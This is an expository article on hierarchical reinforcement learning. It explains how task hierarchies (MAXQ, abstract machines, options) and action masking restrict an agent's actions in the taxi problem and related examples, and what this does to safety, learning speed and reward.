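# Restricting a reinforcement-learning agent's actions with task hierarchies: effects on safety, learning speed and reward

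## Reinforcement learning, subtasks and the taxi problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error how to make a series of decisions. The agent acts on an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a designer splits the task into subtasks and specifies which actions the agent may use in each one. This leaves the agent with fewer behaviours to try, which can shorten learning and make certain mistakes impossible, but the designer may also unintentionally rule out the best behaviour.

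The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, the reward for each such transition, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and the chosen action. A primitive action is a single action, such as moving one square. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and its value function gives the expected total reward from each state onward under that policy. According to Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent's goal is to choose the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. Some tasks run in episodes with a definite end. In tasks that go on indefinitely, a discount factor below 1 shrinks later rewards so that the sum stays finite.

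The agent usually starts without knowing the transition probabilities or the rewards. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, gets round this with a table. The table has one entry, $Q(s,a)$, for each pair of a state and an action, and the entry estimates the total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and lands in state $s'$. It then changes that one entry:

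$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\bigr]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the new evidence, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The bracket adds the reward just received to the best entry for the next state. Once the entries are accurate, the agent acts optimally by picking the action with the largest entry in each state. Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, cites proofs that the table becomes accurate if the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace and the agent keeps trying every action in every state without limit. The second condition requires a lot of experience, and a hierarchy relaxes it.

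### The taxi problem

The same paper introduced the taxi problem, a small test problem that shows this drawback. A taxi drives on a grid of 5 by 5 squares. Four of the squares are stands: Red in the top left corner, Green in the top right, Yellow in the bottom left, and Blue in the bottom row, one square in from the right. Three short walls block some of the sideways moves. Each episode begins with the taxi on a random square, a passenger at a random stand, and a random stand as the destination. The two stands may be the same, but the taxi must still pick the passenger up and put them down. The episode ends when the taxi delivers the passenger. The taxi can be on any of 25 squares, the passenger can be in 5 places (the four stands or the taxi), and there are 4 destinations, which makes 500 states.

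The agent has six primitive actions: North, South, East, West, Pickup and Putdown. Each action brings a reward of −1, and a successful delivery brings an additional +20, so the total reward for the final Putdown is +19. An illegal Pickup or Putdown brings a reward of −10. This seems to replace the usual −1, since Dietterich calls the +20 "additional" but not the −10. A move into a wall leaves the taxi in place and brings the usual −1.

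A common software version, Farama Foundation's *Taxi*, applies the −1 only when no other reward applies, so the Putdown that delivers the passenger earns the full +20 and the same journey scores one point more. The passenger also never starts at the destination, and only 404 of the 500 states can occur. Comparing scores across papers therefore requires checking which version produced them.

In one of Dietterich's examples, the taxi is one move from Red, where a passenger is waiting to go to Blue. The best policy takes ten actions: one move to Red, one Pickup, seven moves to Blue and one Putdown. The actions subtract 10 from the reward and the delivery adds 20, so the total is +10.

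To learn to drive like this, a flat agent, which learns over primitive actions without a hierarchy, needs a table of 3,000 entries by Dietterich's count, six for each of the 500 states. Pickup succeeds only when the taxi is on the square where the passenger is waiting, which happens in 16 states (four stands times four destinations). Putdown succeeds only when the passenger is aboard and the taxi is at the destination, which happens in 4. In the remaining 980 of the 1,000 entries for these two actions, the action fails and brings a penalty of 10, and an agent with a plain table has to learn this separately for each entry.

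If the table starts at zero, with $\alpha$ at 0.25 and no discounting, an illegal Pickup lowers its entry to −2.5, while an ordinary move lowers its own entry only to −0.25, so the agent will mostly prefer moving when it returns to that state. But one square away, the entry for Pickup is still zero. Trying each of the 980 useless combinations once would lose the agent 9,800 points, as many as it would earn from 980 journeys like the one to Blue. An untrained agent chooses more or less at random among six actions, so about a third of its early choices are pickups and putdowns.

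The flat agent has two further handicaps. First, it has to learn the way to Red five times, although the streets are the same each time. It learns the route four times for a passenger waiting there (once per destination) and once for a passenger aboard who wants to go there. Second, the +20 reward is slow to affect the entries for earlier moves. The first delivery raises the entry for Putdown at the destination from 0 to 4.75, but the entry for the move into that square, if the taxi has made it only once, stays at −0.25. It rises to 0.75 only when the taxi makes that move again on a later journey. Dietterich describes this as a general weakness of flat methods, because information about future rewards has to pass back along the whole path, and the paths are long.

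### Subtasks as actions that take several steps

A designer knows that a taxi has to reach the passenger before a pickup makes sense, and subtasks are a way to give the agent that knowledge. A subtask is a part of the task with its own permitted actions and its own termination condition. When the state meets that condition, the subtask ends and control returns to whatever called it. In the taxi problem, Dietterich uses a Get subtask, which ends when the passenger is aboard, and a Put subtask, which ends when the passenger is delivered. Both call a Navigate subtask to drive to a given stand.

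The calls work like subroutine calls in an ordinary program. The top-level task calls Get, Get calls Navigate with Red as its target, and Navigate chooses a move. The agent keeps the unfinished calls on a stack and checks all their termination conditions after every primitive action. If one holds, that subtask ends together with everything it had called, and control returns to the task that called it. The taxi's next move therefore depends on the stack as well as the state. On the same square, with the same passenger, a taxi navigating to Red will move differently from one navigating to Green.

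A subtask counts as one action for the task that calls it. In the journey to Blue, the agent makes only two decisions at the top level. It calls Get, which takes 2 steps and returns a reward of −2, and then Put, which takes 8 steps and returns +12. The total is still +10, but the first choice between Get and Put is two decisions from the end of the episode, whereas a flat agent's first choice is ten decisions from the end.

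A problem of this kind is a semi-Markov decision process, in which a chosen action may take a varying number of steps. It requires the joint probability of the next state and the number of steps taken to reach it, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process requires only the probability of the next state. The reward for an action is the total the agent collects while carrying it out. Any discount factor applies once per step, so a slow subtask reduces the value of what follows more than a quick one does. The taxi problem has no discounting, so time matters only through the reward of −1 for each action.

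Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, generalized this idea. They defined an option as a course of action with three parts: the set of states in which it may start, the policy it follows, and the probability that it stops in each state it reaches. A primitive action is an option that always lasts one step. Their first theorem is that any Markov decision process with a fixed set of options, each of which runs until it stops, is a semi-Markov decision process. This holds because, once an option's policy and stopping rule are fixed, its starting state determines the probabilities of where it will end, how long it will take and how much reward it will collect. Q-learning therefore works almost unchanged, with one update each time an option ends.

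Dietterich proves the matching result for every subtask in a hierarchy, assuming fixed policies for the subtasks below it. While the agent is still learning those lower policies, the subtasks' durations and end states keep changing, which also changes the learning problem for the subtask that calls them.

These definitions are still in use. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) defines an option by the same three parts, and *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) applies the definitions to a type of large neural network, well outside robotics and grid worlds.

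Researchers in automated planning were already treating sequences of actions as single units in the early 1970s, before the idea was used in learning. Dietterich notes that hierarchies can exponentially reduce the computation needed to find a good plan. An early learning system, described in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1992), has managers set tasks for sub-managers, who learn to carry them out. In a simple maze, it eventually explored more efficiently than flat Q-learning. Under "reward hiding", one of the system's two main principles, a manager rewards a sub-manager for obeying even when the order does not serve the level above. Dietterich later objected that the method suits only a particular kind of problem and does not converge to any well-defined optimum. Three more general methods appeared at the end of the 1990s. In Parr and Russell's hierarchies of abstract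 machines, the programmer writes a partial program that leaves some choices for the agent to learn. Sutton and colleagues developed options. Dietterich's own method, MAXQ, asks the programmer only for each subtask's permitted actions, its termination condition and a rating of its possible end states, and the agent learns the rest.

### How a hierarchy restricts behaviour

Dietterich explains that MAXQ restricts actions in two ways. One is to leave some actions out of a subtask. Each subtask has a permitted set of actions and child subtasks that it may call, and the set for Navigate contains only the four moves. A taxi on its way to Red therefore never attempts a Pickup, even in its first episode. Dietterich attributes the hierarchical agents' better early scores to constraints like this one. Get, however, may call Pickup as well as Navigate, and its permitted set alone does not prevent it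 from calling Pickup on the wrong square, so the agent still has to learn from experience where to call Pickup.

The other restriction is that once a subtask calls a child, the child must run until it reaches one of its end states, so every behaviour the parent can learn has to pass through those states. This doesn't reduce the reward in the basic taxi problem, because any sensible journey passes through the passenger's stand anyway. Dietterich's experiments used a harder variant in which the passenger, with probability 0.3, changes destination once the taxi has driven one square from the pickup. The best response is to turn at once, but a taxi in the middle of a Navigate call to the old destination has to finish the call first.

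The other methods of the period could be stricter. Parr and Russell's partial programs impose both restrictions and also fix some of the choices within each subtask. In the original form of options, the programmer wrote a complete policy for each option, and the agent learned only the order in which to use them.

Options restrict the agent only if they replace the primitive actions. Sutton and colleagues illustrate this in a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, with eight options that each lead from a room to one of its exits. When the goal was in a hallway, planning with only these options found an optimal policy after two rounds of calculation, because values spread room by room instead of square by square. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the options alone could not solve the problem because none of them leads there. With the primitive actions added, the planner found nearly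 correct values everywhere by the fourth round. Keeping the primitive actions preserves the best policy, but the agent is no longer guaranteed to avoid any action, and the extra choices can slow planning.

A designer who removes actions needs to find out three things: what the hierarchy actually forbids, since an action missing from one subtask may be available in another; how much experience the agent saves by having less to try; and how much reward it loses compared with the best policy it could have followed with every action available. The answer to one of these questions is a poor guide to the others. In the four rooms, planning with the same eight options was fastest for one goal but could not find a route to the other.

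## Writing down the subtasks and the actions each may use

Before checking or measuring anything, the designer has to write down the hierarchy in a form that a learning program can follow. MAXQ, abstract machines and options each require different information from the designer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats the ideas behind these early methods as central to the field, but says that splitting up a long task helps only when the split is meaningful. With all three methods, the designer has to find that split.

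### MAXQ: an ending, a permitted set and a pseudo-reward

Dietterich defines a subtask by three parts, written $\langle T_i, A_i, \tilde{R}_i \rangle$.

The termination condition $T_i$ divides the environment's states into active states, in which the subtask can run, and terminal states, in which it cannot. A parent can call a subtask only from an active state, so the termination condition is also a guard, a condition that must hold before the call.

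$A_i$ is the permitted set. If a child takes a parameter, as Navigate does, this set also fixes the value the parent passes to it. Get may call Navigate only with the passenger's stand as the target, and Put only with the destination. Navigate to Red and Navigate to Green are two subtasks that share one definition.

The pseudo-reward $\tilde{R}_i$ measures how desirable each terminal state is as an ending for this subtask. In practice, Dietterich marks some terminal states as goals with a pseudo-reward of zero and gives all others the same large penalty, such as −100. The agent uses pseudo-rewards only while learning, and they don't count towards its score.

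In this notation the taxi hierarchy fits into four lines:

| Subtask | Ends when | May call |
|---|---|---|
| Root | the taxi has delivered the passenger | Get, Put |
| Get | the passenger is in the taxi | Pickup, Navigate(passenger's stand) |
| Put | the passenger is not in the taxi | Putdown, Navigate(destination) |
| Navigate(t) | the taxi is at stand t | North, South, East, West |

Each of these subtasks can end only in the way the designer wants, so the pseudo-reward can be zero throughout. The condition for Put ends the subtask after a delivery and also prevents Root from calling Put before the pickup. The task graph is a drawing of the same table, with an arrow from each subtask to everything it may call. Root is at the top, the six primitive actions are at the bottom, and Get and Put both point to Navigate. The graph must not contain a cycle, so a subtask can never call itself, even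 through its children.

The designer has not written any routes, or even the order of Get and Put, which follows from the termination conditions. While the passenger is waiting at a stand, Put is in a terminal state, so Root can only call Get until the passenger is aboard, and after that it can only call Put.

The same conditions remove about half of the 980 useless combinations of state and action that a flat agent has to learn about. They rule out Pickup with the passenger already aboard (100 combinations) and Putdown with nobody aboard (400), but still allow Pickup on the wrong square (384) and Putdown away from the destination (96). Dietterich's definition lets the permitted set vary from state to state, so a designer could also restrict Pickup to the passenger's square and Putdown to the destination. Get and Put would then each have exactly one permitted call in every state, and the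 agent would have only the routes left to learn.

### Abstract machines: a program with choices left open

In *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, Parr and Russell start from a program instead of a list of goals. For example, an agent running the very simple program "repeatedly choose right or down" never considers a policy that goes up or left.

Each machine is a kind of flow chart with its own states, separate from those of the environment. These machine states come in four types. An action state carries out a primitive action. A call state runs another machine as a subroutine. A choice state lets the agent choose among several possible next machine states. A stop state ends the machine and returns control to its caller. After an action or a call, a rule written by the designer determines the next machine state from the current one and some features of the environment.

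Parr and Russell's example is a maze with about 3,600 states, made up of hallways, intersections and obstacles. A robot starts in the top left corner and earns a reward of 5 for reaching the goal. One move in five slips sideways. A hallway machine drives the robot forward until it meets an intersection, where the machine stops, or an obstacle, where it enters a choice state. There it can call either a machine that follows the wall to get round the obstacle or one that backs away before moving forward again. Following the wall is simple, but it fails if the obstacle has a hollow facing the robot. Backing away works for every obstacle in this maze but sometimes wastes steps. The designer knows these tradeoffs but leaves the agent to learn which strategy suits which obstacle.

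The full program has three levels. The top machine does little more than choose among the four compass directions, and it regains control at every intersection or corner. Below it are four hallway machines, one for each direction. Each chooses among four strategies for dealing with obstacles, two that back away and two that follow walls. The lowest level turns these strategies into primitive actions. The robot's sonar readings limit which choices are available. For example, the top machine does not offer the northward hallway at the starting square because there is a wall to the north.

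### Why only the choices are left to learn

In a program with gaps, the agent's next action depends on the machine as well as on the environment, so Parr and Russell combine the machine $H$ and the environment $M$ into a single decision problem, $H \circ M$. Each state of the new problem pairs an environment state with a machine state. When the machine is in an action state, the environment and the machine both move to their next states, and the agent collects the usual reward. When the machine is in a choice state, the agent picks one of the exits, which changes only the machine state and brings no reward.

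Two lemmas connect this problem to the original one. First, $H \circ M$ is itself a Markov decision process, because the machine state and environment state together determine what can happen next and how likely it is. The machine state must therefore record which machine to return to, so a machine with several callers needs a separate copy for each. Second, an optimal policy for $H \circ M$ gives the best policy for $M$ among those the program allows, because each way of settling the choices corresponds to one permitted way of behaving in $M$, with the same rewards.

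The combined problem can be far larger than the original, but most of its states can be removed. Many pairs of environment and machine states can never occur. In many others, the machine is not in a choice state, so the agent has only one option. These pairs can also be removed by treating everything between one choice and the next as a single transition with the total reward and duration. The result is a semi-Markov decision process whose only states are the choice points, the pairs in which the machine is in a choice state. Parr and Russell proved that such a reduced problem exists for every machine and every Markov decision process, and that its optimal policy corresponds to the best policy the machine allows.

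For the taxi problem, a designer could write a machine that chooses moves until the taxi is on the passenger's square, performs Pickup, chooses moves until the taxi is at the destination, performs Putdown, and stops. This machine has 13 states (two choice states, four moves for each of them, Pickup, Putdown and a stop state). With 500 environment states, that makes 6,500 pairs of machine state and environment state. The agent has a choice in only 480 of these pairs. In 384 of them, the passenger is waiting and the taxi is on one of the 24 other squares (24 squares, four stands, four destinations). In the other 96, the passenger is aboard and the taxi is not yet at the destination. The reduced problem therefore has 480 states with four moves in each, so its table needs 1,920 entries, compared with 3,000 for the flat agent.

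Each forced action is merged with the move before it. Driving onto the passenger's square becomes a transition that usually lasts two steps and gives a reward of −2, because the Pickup follows automatically. Driving onto the destination gives +18, which is −1 for the move plus +19 for the Putdown. The agent can no longer attempt an illegal Pickup or Putdown. The best journeys in the basic taxi problem all follow this pattern, so the machine does not exclude them.

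Under the theorem, the value of the reduced problem's solution exactly equals the expected reward from running the program in the original environment. This guarantee covers only the behaviour the program allows, so if the designer has left out the best behaviour, the agent will find the best of what remains.

### Languages that make the programs shorter

Abstract machines become tedious to write as tasks grow. Andre and Russell's *Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes an office robot that delivers mail, patrols four places where rewards sometimes appear, recharges its battery and cleans its camera lens. The environment has 38,400 states. In the original language, the designer needs a separate machine for crossing a room in each direction. To make the robot clean the lens whenever it gets dirty, the designer must also insert the same check after every state of every machine.

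Andre and Russell add four features from ordinary programming. Parameters let one machine handle all directions. Memory variables store values. An interrupt suspends an activity, deals with an event such as a dirty lens, and then resumes the activity. An abort drops the activity, for instance when the battery is low. With these features the office program needs 9 machines instead of 63, and a program for the 3,700-state version of the maze needs 7 instead of 37. The reduction theorem still holds, and the office robot has 7,816 choice points, about a fifth of the number of environment states. An equivalent program in the older language would leave the same choice points, so the new features do not speed up learning by themselves. They make it easier to write a restriction and, presumably, to see whether it is the right one.

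The office task shows why that matters. The designers had assumed that the robot should patrol whenever there was no mail to deliver, but the penalty for late mail was so large that the best behaviour was to wait in the mail room. The program was meant to make the robot patrol by calling Nav, a routine that took a destination but let the agent choose the route. The agent used this freedom to stay in the mail room. When Andre and Russell tightened the program to prevent loitering, Nav again took the robot to its destination, and the agent learned a policy that earned less reward.

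Restricting behaviour through the structure of a program differs from restricting it through subgoals. A machine limits which actions and calls are possible, but the agent chooses among them to maximize the reward for the whole task, whatever the routine is called. A MAXQ subtask has its own goal, so an agent learning Navigate is trying to reach the stand. Andre and Russell suggest that designers examine what the agent has learned and then adjust the program, much as programmers debug software. This matters for safety because a routine called "keep clear of the stairs" doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid them unless the permitted actions enforce it.

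### Options: a start set, a policy and a stopping rule

Options require the designer to specify the most detail about behaviour. To write "drive to Red" as an option for the taxi, the designer specifies a start set (every state in which the taxi is not at Red), a policy (one move for each of the 24 other squares) and a stopping rule (stop with probability 1 at Red and 0 elsewhere). For all four stands, the designer must specify 96 moves that take the taxi correctly around the three walls. A MAXQ agent would learn these routes itself. Dietterich points out that writing complete policies can be hard in real problems.

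The start set saves the designer some work, because the policy needs to cover only the states in which the option can run. Sutton and colleagues give the example of a mobile robot that docks with its battery charger. The option can start only when the charger is in sight, and it stops when the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger, so the designer doesn't have to specify how to dock from another room. Options can also have a time limit, in which case the decision to stop depends on what has happened since the option began, not just on the present state.

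Suppose the agent may choose only from a set of options $O$. Writing $V^*_O(s)$ for the best expected reward it can earn from state $s$, and $V^*(s)$ for the best that any policy can earn, we have

$$V^*_O(s) \le V^*(s).$$

As in the four rooms, adding every primitive action to $O$ makes the two sides equal and lifts the restriction, because the agent can then follow any ordinary policy by choosing options. A taxi with four driving options plus Pickup and Putdown cannot wander the grid at random, but it can still attempt a Pickup on an empty square. Limiting Pickup's start set to the states where it succeeds would prevent this, provided the agent doesn't also have the unrestricted action.

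Restricting an agent's options may not keep it out of a state, even if no option's planned route passes through that state. In the four-room grid from the previous section, the eight hallway options never aim for the middle of a room. Sutton and colleagues put the goal there and trained an agent with only these options. The agent still reached the goal, because a third of its moves went in an unintended direction. The best policy it could learn was to run between hallways until it landed on the goal by accident.

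Researchers have moved towards options that add to the agent's choices without removing any. The survey *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) lets the high-level policy choose among both options and primitive actions, and notes that researchers often assume an option can start in any state. Under these two conventions, options give the agent shortcuts but prohibit nothing. To prohibit actions, a designer has to specify the states where each option can start and exclude unrestricted actions from the high-level policy's choices.

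The survey also describes options whose parts are neural networks or pieces of code. The agent can now learn an option's policy and stopping rule instead of receiving them from the designer. In one such method, option-critic, the designer specifies only the number of options. Murphy notes a common failure where the agent learns to switch options at almost every step, because the best policy does not need long courses of action. When options are learned, the designer also has less to inspect before training, because what each option does is not yet settled.

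### Choosing between them

Abstract machines cover the widest range of restrictions. Parr and Russell's language can express anything from no constraint to a complete solution, and Andre and Russell note that it is at least as expressive as options. Dietterich tested how much of this expressiveness MAXQ could match by rewriting Parr's maze program as a MAXQ hierarchy, and found that the hierarchy captured most, but not all, of the program's knowledge.

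One obstacle was that a MAXQ subtask has no internal memory. A machine that first moves towards a wall and then follows it can use two machine states, but in MAXQ these have to become two subtasks. Another was that a MAXQ subtask has to end based on the state of the world, not on how much work it has done. Parr's machine for backing off takes one step back and five steps sideways, whether or not the steps succeed. Dietterich had to replace this with the goal of getting at least one square back and three squares sideways. He also had to pass in the starting position as a parameter so that the subtask could check whether it had reached the goal.

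The methods also require different knowledge from the designer. To write an option, the designer must know how to carry out the behaviour, but for an abstract machine it is enough to know roughly how and leave the doubtful decisions open. With MAXQ, the designer doesn't need to know how to do a subtask, but must know when it is finished and how good each ending is for the rest of the task. That can be just as hard, since rating the endings perfectly would require knowing how much reward the best policy would collect after each one.

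In return, MAXQ subtasks are easier to reuse. Dietterich explains this with a small maze of two rooms, joined by an upper and a lower door. A robot starts in the left room and has to reach a goal in the right room, with a reward of -1 for each move. The best door depends on where the goal is. With an abstract machine, the agent learns to leave by the better door because it judges its choices by the reward for the whole task, but what it learns about leaving the room then depends on that goal. A MAXQ subtask called Exit, with a pseudo-reward of zero at both doors, takes the nearest door. This is sometimes the wrong one, and how much reward is lost depends on the choice of pseudo-rewards, but the same policy works for any goal.

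The taxi machine with 480 choice points rules out every illegal pickup, but as written it still learns the way to Red five times, just like the flat agent, because every choice point includes the passenger's position and destination. MAXQ uses a single Navigate(Red) subtask for every trip to Red. Andre and Russell argue that parameters can reduce this repetition. They report conditions under which their agents can ignore irrelevant details and still find the best policy the program allows.

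An abstract machine seems the more direct tool for a designer who mainly wants to forbid actions, since every action in it is either written down or offered as an explicit choice. MAXQ is more attractive when the same skill is needed repeatedly, as driving is for the taxi. Its subtasks can be reused because each one ignores what happens after it ends, but ignoring what happens later also allows a design error that is easy to make.

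### A natural definition that makes the agent loop

The robot in the two-room maze can at first move only north, south and east. Dietterich then considers letting it move west too. The subtask Exit already ends when the robot leaves the left room. It seems natural to define GotoGoal, the subtask for the right room, in the same way, so that it ends successfully when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room.

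Suppose the robot has just come through the upper door, two moves from the goal. GotoGoal would lose 2 points by reaching the goal but only 1 by going back through the door, and both endings have a pseudo-reward of zero. Its best policy is therefore to leave. Root then calls Exit, whose best policy is to step back into the right room. Root calls GotoGoal again, and the robot leaves again. From the lower door the goal is six moves away, so leaving is better by a wider margin. Dietterich notes that for all but a few states near the goal, every policy available to Root loops forever. More training cannot help, because both subtasks already follow the best policies under their own definitions.

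This should produce a recognizable pattern in training. Early on, while the robot still moves largely at random, it will sometimes reach the goal by accident and end the episode. As the two subtasks improve, this will happen less often, so episodes will get longer and the total reward will fall. Once the robot has learned the loop, every call to GotoGoal succeeds after a single move, yet the robot loses 2 points per round trip, or 1,000 points over 1,000 moves. A designer who looks only at how often each subtask succeeds will see nothing wrong, but a record of the calls would show Exit and GotoGoal alternating without end.

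The loop disappears if GotoGoal may still end when the robot leaves the room but only reaching the goal counts as success. With the penalty of −100 for any other ending, going back through the upper door scores −101, while walking to the goal scores −2. The penalty would be too small if the goal were more than 101 moves from the door, because leaving would again score better within the subtask.

Dietterich warns that such errors can be hard to avoid in more complex problems, and another was possible in his version of Parr's maze. If the subtask for leaving a hallway ended at any intersection, the robot could finish it most quickly by stepping back into the one it had just left. Dietterich therefore had to specify that the robot must reach the intersection at the far end. Parr's machine did not need this condition, because its agent judges each choice by the reward for the whole task, and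 going back brings the robot no closer to the goal.

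## Checking and enforcing which actions are ruled out

A hierarchy can also permit an action that its designer meant to forbid. Leaving the action out of one subtask does not remove it from the others, and one of those may still allow it in the same state.

Dietterich describes a version of the taxi problem in which each move uses one unit of fuel. If the taxi runs out before the delivery, the agent receives a reward of −20 and the episode ends. Root can therefore call another subtask, Refuel, which drives the taxi to a filling station and uses a new primitive action, Fillup. Suppose a designer wants the taxi never to refuel with a passenger on board. Leaving Fillup out of the permitted set for Put, the subtask that drives the passenger to the destination, is not enough. Once the passenger is aboard, Root can call Refuel instead of Put, and the taxi will fill up with the passenger inside.

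### Testing a state instead of a subtask

An action is possible in a state if at least one chain of calls from Root to that action is open, so the designer has to check every such chain. A chain is open if none of its subtasks has met its termination condition in that state and each caller is allowed to make the next call.

Dietterich proved the part of this test that concerns termination. A subtask cannot run in a state if every path from Root down to it contains a subtask whose termination condition holds in that state. He called this "shielding" and used it to save memory, since the agent needs no values for a subtask in states where it cannot run. The lemma is unrelated to the safety components that researchers now call shields, but a designer can use it to check where a subtask is ruled out. In the refuelling example, the path through Refuel is open whenever the tank isn't full. If Refuel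 also terminates whenever a passenger is aboard, the path is closed in those states. However, a taxi that sets off with a passenger and too little fuel can then no longer refuel to complete the journey.

The agent checks termination conditions after every primitive action, but it consults a permitted set only when it makes a call. Suppose Get may call Navigate only with at least five units of fuel. If the taxi makes the call with five units and drives two squares, it is still navigating with three, even though Get could not call Navigate with that little fuel. A condition that must hold throughout a subtask therefore belongs in that subtask's termination condition or in the permitted set of the lowest subtask, which the agent consults before every primitive action.

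For a small problem, a program can run the test by starting at Root in each state and following every open call, while keeping track of calls that began in earlier states. For a large problem, the designer can compare the subtasks' conditions instead of checking each state. For example, Get requires an empty taxi, so any chain of calls through Get is closed in every state with a passenger aboard.

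### Counting the illegal actions that remain

The taxi problem is small enough for an exact count. The figures below are a calculation from Dietterich's rules, not his own results. They assume that Pickup is legal only on the square where the passenger is waiting, and Putdown only at the destination with the passenger aboard. (If the taxi could legally set the passenger down at any stand, there would be 12 fewer illegal putdowns for the flat agent.)

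| Restriction | Illegal pickups | Illegal putdowns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (flat agent) | 484 | 496 | 980 |
| Pickup only in Get, Putdown only in Put, both callable in any state | 484 | 496 | 980 |
| As above, but Get only with an empty taxi and Put only with a full one | 384 | 96 | 480 |
| As above, with Pickup and Putdown limited to the right squares | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each entry counts state-action pairs, and the first row breaks down the flat agent's 980 useless pairs. Dividing the actions between Get and Put removes none of these pairs if Root can call either subtask at any time. The agent will probably make fewer illegal attempts, because Navigate no longer offers either action, but it can still try both actions in every state.

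The guards on Get and Put, which come from their termination conditions, account for the entire reduction to 480. Removing the rest requires guards on Pickup and Putdown. Dietterich defines primitive actions as always executable, so these guards have to go in the permitted set of each subtask that calls either action. In the taxi hierarchy, only one subtask calls each action. If a designer later gave Root direct access to Pickup and forgot the guard, all 484 illegal pickups would become possible again, even though Get's definition had not changed. A filter that checks every primitive action just before it reaches the environment avoids this problem, because the designer writes the rule once and it applies whichever subtask is running.

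### Forbidding an action does not forbid an outcome

Ruling out every illegal pickup and putdown does not prevent the taxi in the fuel version from running out of fuel. It can still run out inside Navigate, which contains only the four moves. Each move is legal, but a series of them can use up the fuel, which is the outcome the designer wanted to avoid.

Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, call an action valid only if it is both applicable, meaning its preconditions hold, and safe, meaning it does not lead to a catastrophe such as walking into lava. A Pickup on an empty square is inapplicable, which the agent can establish by comparing two positions. A move into lava is applicable but unsafe, and ruling it out requires knowing where the move leads.

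Suppose one square in the middle of the taxi's grid is flooded, with no walls beside it. If every move works as intended, the designer has to forbid four moves to keep the taxi out, one from each neighbouring square. If moves sometimes slip sideways, as they do in Parr and Russell's maze, the designer has to forbid 12 of the 16 moves from those squares. From the square west of the flood, for example, East enters it directly and North or South may slip into it, so only West is safe.

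Running out of fuel is harder to prevent, because the mistake comes long before the bad outcome. A taxi with three units of fuel, four moves from the filling station, will run out whatever it does. Forbidding the move that uses its last unit would leave it with no allowed moves. The rule has to apply earlier, so that once the taxi has just enough fuel to reach the station, it can only make moves that bring it closer.

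Checking only the high-level choice is not enough. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the policy that carries out a safe option can still take unsafe actions, so safety filters must act on primitive actions. A high-level policy may also set goals that the lower level cannot reach, especially in unfamiliar situations, according to the same textbook.

### Masking actions in a neural policy

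A restriction is easy to enforce when the agent stores its values in a table, because the program skips the entries for forbidden actions when it looks for the largest value. Many current agents instead use a neural network, which takes the state as input and produces a score for every action, even those that make no sense in that state. An action mask removes the forbidden actions after the network scores them and before the agent chooses one.

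Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, set out the procedure, which earlier papers had described in a few sentences at most. The network gives action $a$ a score $z_a$. The program replaces the score of each forbidden action with minus infinity (in practice, a number such as −100,000,000). It then converts the scores to probabilities in the usual way, by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. A forbidden action contributes zero to the total, so the allowed actions share the whole probability:

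$$\pi'(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_{b\ \text{allowed in}\ s} e^{z_b}}$$

After the agent acts, a policy-gradient method adjusts the scores to make actions with good results more likely. If the agent took action $a$, the slope of $\log \pi'(a \mid s)$ is $1 - \pi'(a \mid s)$ with respect to the score of $a$, $-\pi'(b \mid s)$ with respect to the score of any other allowed action $b$, and zero with respect to the score of a forbidden action. The method multiplies these slopes by the reward that followed and by a small step size, and adds the results to the scores.

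An untrained taxi gives all six actions a score of 1, so each has a probability of about 0.17. The passenger is waiting on another square, so the mask removes Pickup and Putdown, and the probability of each of the four moves rises to 0.25. The taxi goes North and eventually collects a total reward of +10. The slope is 0.75 for North, −0.25 for each of the other moves, and 0 for Pickup and Putdown. Multiplying these slopes by the reward and a step size of 0.01 gives the changes in score: North rises to 1.075, the other moves fall to 0.975, and Pickup and Putdown stay at 1. The next time the taxi is in this state, it will go North with a probability of about 0.27.

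Huang and Ontañón proved that the gradient computed with the mask applied is a proper policy gradient for the masked policy. In each state, the mask leaves an action's score unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable, as the standard policy-gradient theorem requires.

The program must use the masked probabilities both when it chooses an action and when it updates the policy. If it applies the mask only when choosing, the slope is 0.83 for North and −0.17 for each of the other five actions, so a successful move also lowers the scores for Pickup and Putdown, which the taxi never tried. Huang and Ontañón tested this "naive" version and found that it scored at least as well as correct masking on all but the largest map. But it changed the policy much more abruptly between updates, and on the largest map it needed 49% of the training run to solve the task,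 compared with 18% for the correct version.

### Masks compared with penalties

The usual alternative is to let the agent try invalid actions and penalize it for them, as the taxi problem does with its reward of −10. Huang and Ontañón compared the two methods in μRTS, a simplified strategy game in which a worker harvests resources. At each step, the agent chooses a unit to command by selecting a square on the map. Usually only two squares hold a unit it can command, so a random choice is valid 12.5% of the time on a 4-by-4 map but only about 0.3% of the time on a 24-by-24 map. The table shows the average reward per episode at the end of training. The penalty column gives the best result from four penalty settings (0, −0.01, −0.1 and −1).

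| Map | Mask | Best penalty | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

On the larger maps, most of the penalized agents learned to avoid invalid choices. With a penalty of −0.1 on the 10 by 10 map, agents made no invalid choices at the end of training, but they also earned no reward. The largest penalty gave the worst results, apparently because it discouraged exploration.

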